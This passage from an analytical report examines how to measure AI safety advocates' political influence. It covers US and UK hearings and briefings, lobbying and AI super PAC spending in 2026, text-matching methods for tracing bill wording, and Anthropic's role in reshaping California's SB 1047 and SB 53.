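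Using the same definitions as for the forums, the 21 witnesses include no clear advocates under the narrow definition, two under the middle one (Bengio and Russell) and four under the broad one, which adds Altman and Dario Amodei. Counting Toner and Saunders as independent advocates would raise the middle count to four and the broad count to six.

Leach shows that senators and industry witnesses shared assumptions, but her evidence that the senators got them from the witnesses is weaker. She illustrates the belief that AI is inevitable by quoting William Dally of Nvidia, who said the genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally did not testify until the third, in September, so Booker could have picked up the idea from industry elsewhere but not from Dally's testimony. One of the most extravagant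 estimates of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, whom Leach classifies purely as an academic. A researcher would need to know what the senators believed beforehand to show that the hearings changed their assumptions.

The same hearings include a fairly clear example of access without influence. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, but at the hearing where they testified, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he did not think a pause was going to happen.

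### Congress in 2025 and 2026

In late June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI at which several members asked about superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes their awareness as unthinkable just months before. Representative Jill Tokuda asked Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a campaign group, whether a country that lost control of its AI might create a danger the whole world would have to contain. The other witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic and Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst. Advocates therefore made up one third of the panel under the narrow and middle definitions and two thirds under the broad one.

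The hearing was mainly about beating China, so a researcher who recorded only its official topic would miss the discussion of superintelligence. That discussion may be better evidence of members' interest than the eighth Insight Forum, because the members raised the subject themselves at a hearing about something else.

In the week of the hearing, the moratorium on state AI laws seemed likely to pass, and within days the Senate had removed it. This timing doesn't show that the hearing caused the removal. The hearing took place in the House, and Transformer reports that the governor of Arkansas and several Republican senators, who had no evident connection with the hearing, opposed the moratorium. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced at the hearing that he was already working on an "AGI Safety Act", which would require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values,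 so that day's testimony can't have given him the idea.

The closed-door briefing that Bernie Sanders arranged for fellow senators in September 2026 had an even higher share of advocates. Of the three speakers LaCasse named in advance, Tegmark was an advocate under the narrow definition, and Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra also count under the other two definitions. This is weak evidence about the Senate as a whole, because one senator chose the speakers. It would be more informative to know how many senators attended and whether they already agreed with Sanders.

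| Event | Places | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth Insight Forum, December 2023 | 17 | 1 (6%) | 3 (18%) | 5 (29%) |
| All nine Insight Forums, autumn 2023 | 174 | 2 (1%) | 4 (2%) | 8 (5%) |
| Six "Oversight of AI" hearings, 2023–2024 | 21 | 0 (0%) | 2 (10%) | 4 (19%) |
| House hearing, June 2025 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 2 (67%) |
| Sanders's briefing, September 2026 (expected speakers) | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |

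The rise in the shares over time is not evidence of a trend. The two most recent events are in the table because advocates were known to have spoken, or were due to speak, at them. A fair comparison would need every AI hearing in each year, or a random sample of them. Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy*, a law firm's summary from May 2024, says that congressional committees had already held more than 50 hearings on AI that year. Nobody seems to have classified all the witnesses at those hearings, who would number about 175 if each hearing averaged 3.5, like the six Leach studied.

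### Advocates' own counts

Many private meetings appear only in figures that the advocates publish themselves. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Most of the American contact was with staff. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by the pseudonymous supporter lgonza and a co-author, puts the number of members of Congress ControlAI had briefed at 18.

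ControlAI's largest campaign is in Britain, where it began contacting parliamentarians in December 2024 without any existing connections. By 5 May 2026 it reported that it had held more than 160 meetings and that 125 politicians had signed its statement on superintelligence. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so roughly 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

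To judge whether 125 was a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it to be among the fastest. It gained about eight signatories a month with roughly three staff working on parliament. But the ranking depends on which signatories are counted. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, or seven a month, while ControlAI signed up about three MPs a month. The People's Pledge also had wealthy and well-connected leaders, and 61% of the public already supported a referendum when it began, whereas ControlAI was asking politicians to back a cause that many had never heard of.

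The people who made the comparison are close to the campaign. They belong to a community that some ControlAI staff helped to found, they used ControlAI's figures, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft, all of which they disclose. Outsiders can check public signatures fairly easily, but they have to take the number of meetings on trust.

About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email, so the briefings did not necessarily persuade half of them. ControlAI could test the effect of its outreach by inviting lawmakers in a random order and comparing those already invited with those not yet invited. If the first group signed, spoke or tabled amendments more often, the outreach would be the likely reason.

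The signatures also show support for something milder than ControlAI's main aim. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but it asks only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that the group later began arguing for a prohibition on superintelligence. A politician who signed the statement may not accept that argument. Signatories may also become less worried over time. Lieu, who according to lgonza was the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI's campaign, sounded less alarmed by May 2024.

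British ministers, unlike backbenchers, must disclose their meetings. For the fifteen months to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, while all non-industry groups together had 28. The 530 isn't directly comparable with ControlAI's 160, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and nobody publishes how often companies meet them. But the figures suggest that industry mostly had access to ministers, while ControlAI mostly had access to backbenchers and peers, who could press the government from outside.

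The Center for AI Policy reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, writes that it met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour each time, so the number of different people it met must be much smaller than 406. Repeat visits may be a better sign of access than first meetings. Green-Lowe concedes that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, because refusing would cause more offence. He points instead to senior aides who approached the group for advice, and to offices that invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, for which it submitted fifteen proposals.

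Green-Lowe published these figures in an appeal for money, warning that the group would have to shut down unless it found funding within 30 days. It did shut down. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a post by a former staff member, blames both the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and funders who preferred research to advocacy. On whether the work had an impact, the post says "we don't really know". This is more credible than most claims in the debate, because a former staff member who wanted donors to fund a successor had every reason to claim more.

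### What access leads to

A group's access may partly reflect something else it has, such as money. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members who had donated to political campaigns. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors and described them to the rest only as constituents, so the two groups of offices should otherwise have responded alike.

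In Kalla and Broockman's study of 191 congressional offices, offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available 12.5% of the time for people they knew to be donors and 2.4% of the time for constituents. When Kalla and Broockman also counted other senior staff, donors got access three to four times as often as constituents. These percentages represent only a small number of meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

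If AI safety advocates get more meetings after their donors start spending on elections, the spending could be the reason, and measuring access would then partly duplicate measuring spending. But advocates can also gain access in other ways. ControlAI got many of its meetings by writing to strangers, and Bengio and Russell were invited to testify because of their scientific reputations. The experiment tested whether donors got meetings, but not whether they changed anyone's mind in them.

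The Insight Forums led to a roadmap from the Senate AI working group. *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that the roadmap made minimal calls for explicit guardrails and called for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. On catastrophic risk, the senators encouraged committees to work out when the government should require testing before a model's release, and to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how much danger it would pose. They also supported funding for the new US AI Safety Institute. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, found mostly critical reactions, although IBM's chief executive commended the roadmap.

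The working group's summaries help explain this result. All the guests at the second forum supported large increases in research funding, and the senators endorsed a specific sum. The guests at the eighth forum disagreed sharply about catastrophic risk but mostly agreed that it needed more research, and the senators recommended more study. The advocates had access, but so did people who thought the advocates' fears were baseless, and the roadmap largely reflected what both sides could accept.

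There are a few examples of access changing what politicians do, rather than just getting advocates a polite hearing. Green-Lowe says that three congressional offices accepted his group's edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. If so, the meetings changed the text of legislation, which is closer to influencing policy than a friendly conversation is. But he does not name the offices, so outsiders can't check the claim, and none of the bills became law.

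ControlAI has a better documented case. On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI's campaign, and other MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. According to lgonza, ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and MPs from three parties sponsored it. A researcher can trace the lobbying to a written proposal, but not to a law, because the Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

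Access sometimes leads mainly to more access. Andrea credits ControlAI's work with a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian parliament. Bourgon, Tegmark, Andrea and a colleague from ControlAI were among the witnesses. An indicator that counted briefings and hearings would record these hearings as further gains, even if no Canadian policy had changed. Attention also does not always lead to commitment. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, an advocate counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, but only about three who are much more deeply committed.

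The British campaign had not won its central request by the summer. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), published on 30 July, still put the number of supporters at "more than 125", close to the figure for early May. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, said success would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails in place.

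## Lobbying and election spending

In the United States, money is easier to trace than meetings. Federal lobbyists must file quarterly reports that name their clients, the subjects they raised and the chambers or agencies they contacted, and that estimate each client's total spending. They don't have to disclose which officials they met, what they asked for, or how much was spent on each subject, so lobbyists for and against mandatory testing of frontier models could file almost identical reports. Groups can also leave out most of their research, public campaigning and work in state capitals.

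### Counting lobbyists

The best-known figures come from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict AI regulation. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House disclosure records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. 90% of the lobbyists they found in 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

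The number of lobbyist-client pairs working on AI rose by 265%, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. A lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times in these figures, which *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) wrongly reports as numbers of individual lobbyists. The number of individuals rose more slowly, from 1,332 to 3,570, which was about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Over the same period, the number of clients rose from 304 to 1,024. Dividing pairs by clients gives an average of 5.5 AI lobbyists per client in 2022 and 6.0 in 2025, which suggests that most of the growth in pairs came from more organisations lobbying on AI rather than from bigger teams.

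Tanglis and O'Grady warn that searching for particular phrases misses some lobbying, such as work on data centres that a client describes as "energy infrastructure". It can also exaggerate the amount of AI lobbying, because a hospital association that mentions AI once in a long list counts as much as a company that lobbies almost entirely on AI.

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025. The other 18% includes unions and universities as well as advocacy organisations, so the AI safety groups' share must be smaller, but the study doesn't report it separately. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all corporate, and the one with the fewest had 28. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the safety group that lobbies in Washington, therefore had at most 28, compared with 91 for the US Chamber of Commerce, 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta.

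The difference in money is probably larger. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* cites an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, but about an eighth of the other four companies' combined quarterly average in 2025.

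Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in corporate lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. But Congress also didn't regulate AI from 2020 to 2022, when AI lobbying was flat. Companies may also hire lobbyists because regulation starts to look likely, in which case their spending would rise when advocates were doing well. The Swiss study of energy policy is another reason to doubt that bigger budgets bring more success.

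### The two election networks

Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) how much they spend for or against each federal candidate. Two super PAC networks dominated AI-related election spending in 2026, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

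Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. Its large donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First launched a few months later to push for stronger safeguards. Anthropic backs it heavily, so whether it belongs to the safety movement depends on whether we count AI companies as part of that movement.

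Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, argues that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). If he is right, some of the opposing money is evidence that the advocates had already become a threat.

The networks' fundraising claims are hard to compare. Leading the Future announced $125 million early in 2026, but Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) found that its super PAC had reported raising only $50.1 million in 2025. By April, Leading the Future claimed more than $140 million for its whole network, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) notes that the group doesn't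 disclose its donors and can't use Anthropic's $20 million for political purposes.

FEC filings can also fail to show who ultimately receives the money. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the networks' spending for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises that analysis, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog complained that this concealed which consultants and advertisers were paid, but the FEC had too few commissioners to act. The filings also don't cover state elections, where Meta and others were spending too.

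Estimates of what AI groups spent on federal races differ by about $20 million. Molly White, a technology writer who runs the tracker Tech Influence Watch, put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (*A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026). The Intercept's figures add up to $59.2 million by 26 October.

The Intercept counted only the two main networks, while *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) included every super PAC focused on AI and had one more week of data. The extra groups include the conservative Alliance for a Better Future; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation; and You Can Push Back, a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The amounts that White, Stan and Rogelberg give for particular groups and races explain more than half of the gap.

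| Spending | Approximate amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Two main networks, primaries | 50.7 |
| Two main networks, general election to 26 October | 8.5 |
| Other groups in New York's 12th district | 6 |
| Leading the Future, general election after 26 October | 2.6 |
| Alliance for a Better Future, Senate races | 2 |
| You Can Push Back in Colorado and Guardrails Alliance in North Carolina | 1.6 |
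| Remaining difference | 7.6 |
| White's total for all AI super PACs, 3 November | 79 |

The two analyses also give different figures for spending on competitive races, but they cover different sets of spending. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. White found that 72% of the money she tracked went to competitive races, but her figure includes primaries as well as spending by cryptocurrency groups, which spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. Sledge agrees that most of the AI networks' primary money went to races in doubt. The networks spent heavily in a few primaries and then mostly avoided close general elections.

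Rogelberg cites figures from late June showing that "pro-safety" super PACs had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" ones $22 million. The safety side's lead came entirely from one primary. Outside that race, it spent about $9 million and its opponents about $14 million.

### New York's 12th district

The primary, on 23 June 2026, was for the Democratic nomination in a safe Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Estimates of spending in his favour vary because some cover only Public First. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts Public First's spending at roughly $13 million and Stan at about $15 million. City & State (2026) gives around $18 million, including Larsen's fund.

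Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted.

This was a defeat for Public First, which had hoped to show politicians that it could protect anyone who championed AI regulation. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the network wanted to be able to say it had elected such a champion. More than half of the money it had spent on elections by then was spent on a candidate who lost.

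The advocates' policies did much better than their candidate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. After winning, he promised to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores and said he would not take his cues from either company. If he votes that way, the advocates will get the same AI votes from the seat as they would have got from Bores. They did well on preference attainment, but they can't credit the $15 million for it, because their candidate lost and Lasher already supported the RAISE Act.

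Bores had made AI his main subject, and in Congress he might have drafted bills and recruited colleagues as well as voting. Few members are deeply committed to the issue, so one more could have mattered. White was more sceptical before the vote, telling Michigan Public that one junior member was unlikely to have an enormous impact on AI regulation in the next couple of years.

It is also doubtful that Leading the Future caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was already the expected winner, had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin had an obvious reason to say this, and Bores's supporters were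 also spending millions of dollars on advertising, so we can't tell from his rise in the polls whether the backlash or their advertising helped him.

Leading the Future may have cared less about this seat than about influencing other politicians. According to The Argument, the group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and probably made other candidates hesitate to oppose the industry. To find the same effect in AI policy, a researcher would need to know whether legislators dropped bills or softened their positions after seeing what happened to Bores. At least one legislator, Doug Fiefia of Utah, did not. Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won on the same day that Bores lost.

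### Why win rates mislead

By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, according to CNBC. Ten of Public First's 11 had also won. The two networks disagree about regulation, but both could claim success rates above 90% because they rarely competed in the same race and usually backed people who were likely to win anyway. However, about $13 million of the $20 million that Public First had spent went to the one candidate who lost, so its success rate falls from 91% to roughly 35% when weighted by spending.

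White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains the tactic using Fairshake, which publicised a success rate of about 92% for the 2026 elections. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Suppose favourites win 97% of the time (an assumed figure) and competitive races are coin tosses. A network whose money made no difference would then expect to win

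74 × 0.97 + 18 × 0.50 ≈ 81 races

out of 92, or 88%. Fairshake won 84, and a surplus of three could easily be chance. Even a larger surplus might mean only that it was good at spotting winners.

Counting only competitive races removes much of this padding, but factors other than AI spending still affect the results. In November, Leading the Future's largest general election bet failed. Stan reports that its affiliates spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost, and *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026) reports that the Democrats took both the House and the Senate. A national swing against the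 Republicans could explain Graham's defeat even if AI had no effect on the race.

Public First's own results fit that explanation. It spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his seat to a Democrat. In Alabama it spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, and he then lost to a Democrat. Sam Altman, whose company's president was one of the largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and his assessment may be more informative than either network's.

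Voters often had no way to express a view on AI policy, because the advertisements were about something else. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an ad in which Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" without explicitly mentioning AI. Gober won his primary, but his voters can hardly have given him a mandate for light regulation. AI was also a low priority for most people. Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown faster than any other issue's.

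Data centres were a more visible issue. Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline". On general election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Some AI safety advocates may welcome limits on construction because the limits could slow AI development. But people who vote against a data centre to protect their water supply or keep down their electricity bills may have no opinion on whether developers should test frontier models for catastrophic risks. They may also be satisfied if the company builds it somewhere else.

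## Tracing bill text to advocates

An AI bill has to set out what developers must do, whereas an election advertisement can avoid the subject of AI. Researchers can compare the bill's wording with what advocates proposed and, if the wording changed along the way, look for whoever wanted the change. This is closer to measuring influence than counting meetings or donations. But the group that wrote a clause did not necessarily cause it to become law, since a legislator who already wanted the clause may only have needed someone to draft it. A bill can also keep a sponsor's wording after losing most of what the sponsor wanted.

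### Sponsors and drafts

In most American legislatures, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. California also has outside sponsors, organisations that propose a bill or help its author develop it. The legislature's analyses name them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* names the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) names Economic Security California Action, Encode (the same group under a shorter name) and the Secure AI Project.

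The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project are AI safety advocates under the narrow definition. Economic Security California Action does not meet any of the definitions. Its director, Teri Olle, supported SB 1047 as a way to "hold Big Tech accountable", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Encode is harder to classify because it campaigns on deepfakes and children's safety as well as catastrophic risk. Safety advocates therefore made up one or two of the three sponsors of each bill, although SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047.

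Sponsor records also don't show who approached whom. Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023, five months before he introduced SB 1047. Advocates may have persuaded him before then, or supplied expertise to a senator who already agreed with them.

An outside group's own draft is better evidence because a researcher can compare it with the bill. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compares nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobby with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. No similar archive seems to exist for AI safety groups. These groups publish many of their proposals, but edits they suggest privately, such as those Green-Lowe says three congressional offices accepted, rarely become public.

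### How text matching works

Software can search for copied passages that nobody has reported. DSSG's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, built by fellows of a data science programme in 2015, compares a document with about 500,000 state bills and 2,400 pieces of model legislation (ready-made bills that lobby groups write for legislators). Comparing every pair of documents word by word could take thousands of years, so a search engine first picks the 100 documents that look most similar. The tool then looks for matching passages using the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists developed to compare genetic sequences.

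The algorithm adds 2 points for each word that matches and subtracts 1 for each mismatch or gap. Let H(i, j) be the best score for a passage ending at word i of one text and word j of the other. Then

H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1}

where s is 2 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. The zero lets a new match start anywhere, so the algorithm can find one copied page in a 900-page bill.

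Suppose an advocacy group proposes "A developer shall report each safety incident within 72 hours" and a bill says "A large developer shall report each critical safety incident within 15 days". (Both clauses are invented.) The best alignment is:

| Proposal | Bill | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | +2 | 2 |
| (gap) | large | −1 | 1 |
| developer shall report each | developer shall report each | +8 | 9 |
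| (gap) | critical | −1 | 8 |
| safety incident within | safety incident within | +6 | 14 |
| 72 hours | 15 days | −2 | 12 |

The score peaks at 14, so the algorithm stops at "within" and discards the deadline. But the two sides may have been fighting over the deadline. The software would report a close match even if the advocates had lost on the only point that mattered to them.

Paraphrase causes the opposite mistake. If the bill said "Companies must notify the state of every dangerous malfunction no later than three days afterwards", it would require much the same thing as the proposal, but the two clauses would score 0 because they have no words in common.

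Boilerplate creates false matches. Many California bills include a standard clause saying that if a court strikes down one provision, the rest remain in force. Because the clause is about 40 words long, two unrelated bills that contain it would score about 80, almost six times the score of the clauses on incident reports.

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, correct for this by comparing the vocabulary of each match with that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches. If S is the original score and c is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, the adjusted score is

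S* = S × (1 − c)

If the standard clause has an average similarity of 0.7 and the reporting clause 0.2 (again invented figures), their adjusted scores are 24 and 11.2. The correction narrows the difference, but the standard clause still ranks higher because it is longer.

Linder and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of similar legislation, checking whether high-scoring pairs came from the same list. Pairs that scored above 100 reliably did, but most pairs from the same list scored lower, so a low score is little evidence that two bills are unrelated. On a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, the algorithm scored 0.17, compared with 0.15 for a simpler comparison of vocabulary and 0.06 for guessing.

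DSSG found that scores above 100, equivalent to at least 50 matching words, gave the best results. Journalists at USA Today and the Arizona Republic used a different scale, from 0 to 100, and counted only bills that scored 80 or more. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the journalists estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 bills that scored below 80.

Even an exact match may not mean that an advocate supplied the text. Legislators often reuse text from failed bills to save time, as a software developer whose organisation supplied the detector's bills told StateScoop. The detector's published results also leave out comparisons within a state, so the same approach would have missed any text carried over from SB 1047 to SB 53.

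### The 10^26 threshold and Biden's order

A short, unusual phrase can be better evidence of a common source than a long match. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports from developers of models trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". The same 12 words appear in SB 53's definition of a frontier model. They would add only 24 points to a matching score, but two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen them independently.

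Advocates had suggested the number before the government adopted it. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and many co-authors, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. Some of the co-authors worked for AI companies, so under the narrow definition the paper is only partly the work of safety advocates. The claim that advocates influenced the number passes a hoop test, but the evidence is not conclusive. Officials could have chosen 10^26 because it is a round number just above the estimated computing power of the largest models of the time.

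The compute threshold became much weaker evidence of advocates' influence after Biden's executive order used it in October 2023. Anyone who wanted to regulate frontier models could then copy it from the order, even if they had never read anything by a safety advocate. The threshold still helps researchers trace one law to another, because California legislators kept using the order's definition after Trump revoked the order.

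Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, had helped write the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biological risks. If the report is right, people funded by a major AI safety donor had unusually close access. But outsiders can't compare RAND's advice with the order, so they can't tell which provisions it changed, if any. Officials might have asked RAND for technical help with reporting rules they had already decided to impose.

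RAND studies many subjects, including health care and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't count as an advocate under any of the three definitions. Open Philanthropy counts under the middle definition, but a grant to RAND doesn't show that Open Philanthropy wrote or approved RAND's advice.

### How Anthropic changed SB 1047

The best-documented case of someone changing the text of an AI safety bill involves a company, Anthropic. On 23 July 2024, it sent the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee a detailed list of changes it wanted. The letter, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), objected to letting the state sue developers before any harm had occurred and to creating a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic wanted developers to publish safety protocols but decide for themselves what to put in them. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the protocol's quality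 when deciding whether the developer was liable.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund before he joined Encode, sets out the changes. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and removed a rule requiring uniform prices, as Anthropic had asked.

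One smaller but especially informative change concerned fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new purpose. Anthropic had proposed that anyone who fine-tunes a model should take on a developer's duties only after spending $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The amended bill set a permanent threshold of $10 million.

Wiener acknowledged Anthropic's part in this in a statement quoted by TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. He said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", though not everything the company wanted. This is close to the thank-you email of the smoking-gun test, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic caused each change, because other people had similar complaints. For example, Calvin attributes the end of the pricing rule to feedback from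 startups and larger companies.

Anthropic didn't get everything it asked for. The bill kept a duty on cloud companies to check who was buying large amounts of computing power, and it kept the board overseeing frontier models, expanding it from five members to nine. It still gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days. Some amendments made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols instead of sending them only to the regulator, and the state would write binding rules for auditors.

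Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain. *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (Waters, 2024) describes the letter as support for the bill. If advocates thought a weaker bill had a better chance of becoming law, they may have gained from the changes despite losing provisions, but Newsom's veto makes this impossible to check.

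### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In his veto message, quoted in a later analysis from the California Legislature, Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and it published its final report in June 2025. Wiener based much of SB 53 on its recommendations.

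SB 53 keeps several parts of SB 1047: the threshold of 10^26 training operations, published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It drops the duty to take reasonable care, the annual audits, the required ability to shut a model down and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It also adds duties, such as sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models companies use internally.

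SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 letter more closely than it resembles the bill that the safety groups had sponsored:

| Subject | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New regulator | Abolish it | Division abolished, board kept | None |
| Safety protocol | Publish it, but let the company choose its contents | Publish it and take reasonable care | Publish it and follow it; the company chooses how to manage risks |
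| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower rules for contractors | Remove them | Narrower | None |
| Checks on cloud customers | Remove them | Kept | None |
| Independent audits | No change requested | Annual | None |
| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the protocol | Depends partly on the quality of the protocol | No provision |

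In each of the first five rows of the table, Anthropic asked for a softer rule, and SB 53 has one. In 2024 Wiener had flatly refused Anthropic's requests on the reporting deadline and the cloud checks. Anthropic also wanted poor protocols to count against a company after a catastrophe, but SB 53 does not include that.

This pattern fits the idea that Anthropic had a lasting influence on California's approach, but it also fits what several others requested. Other companies had asked for less regulation too, and Newsom's working group also recommended transparency, as the Secure AI Project pointed out in its letter supporting SB 53. After the veto, any bill that Newsom would sign was also likely to be lighter.

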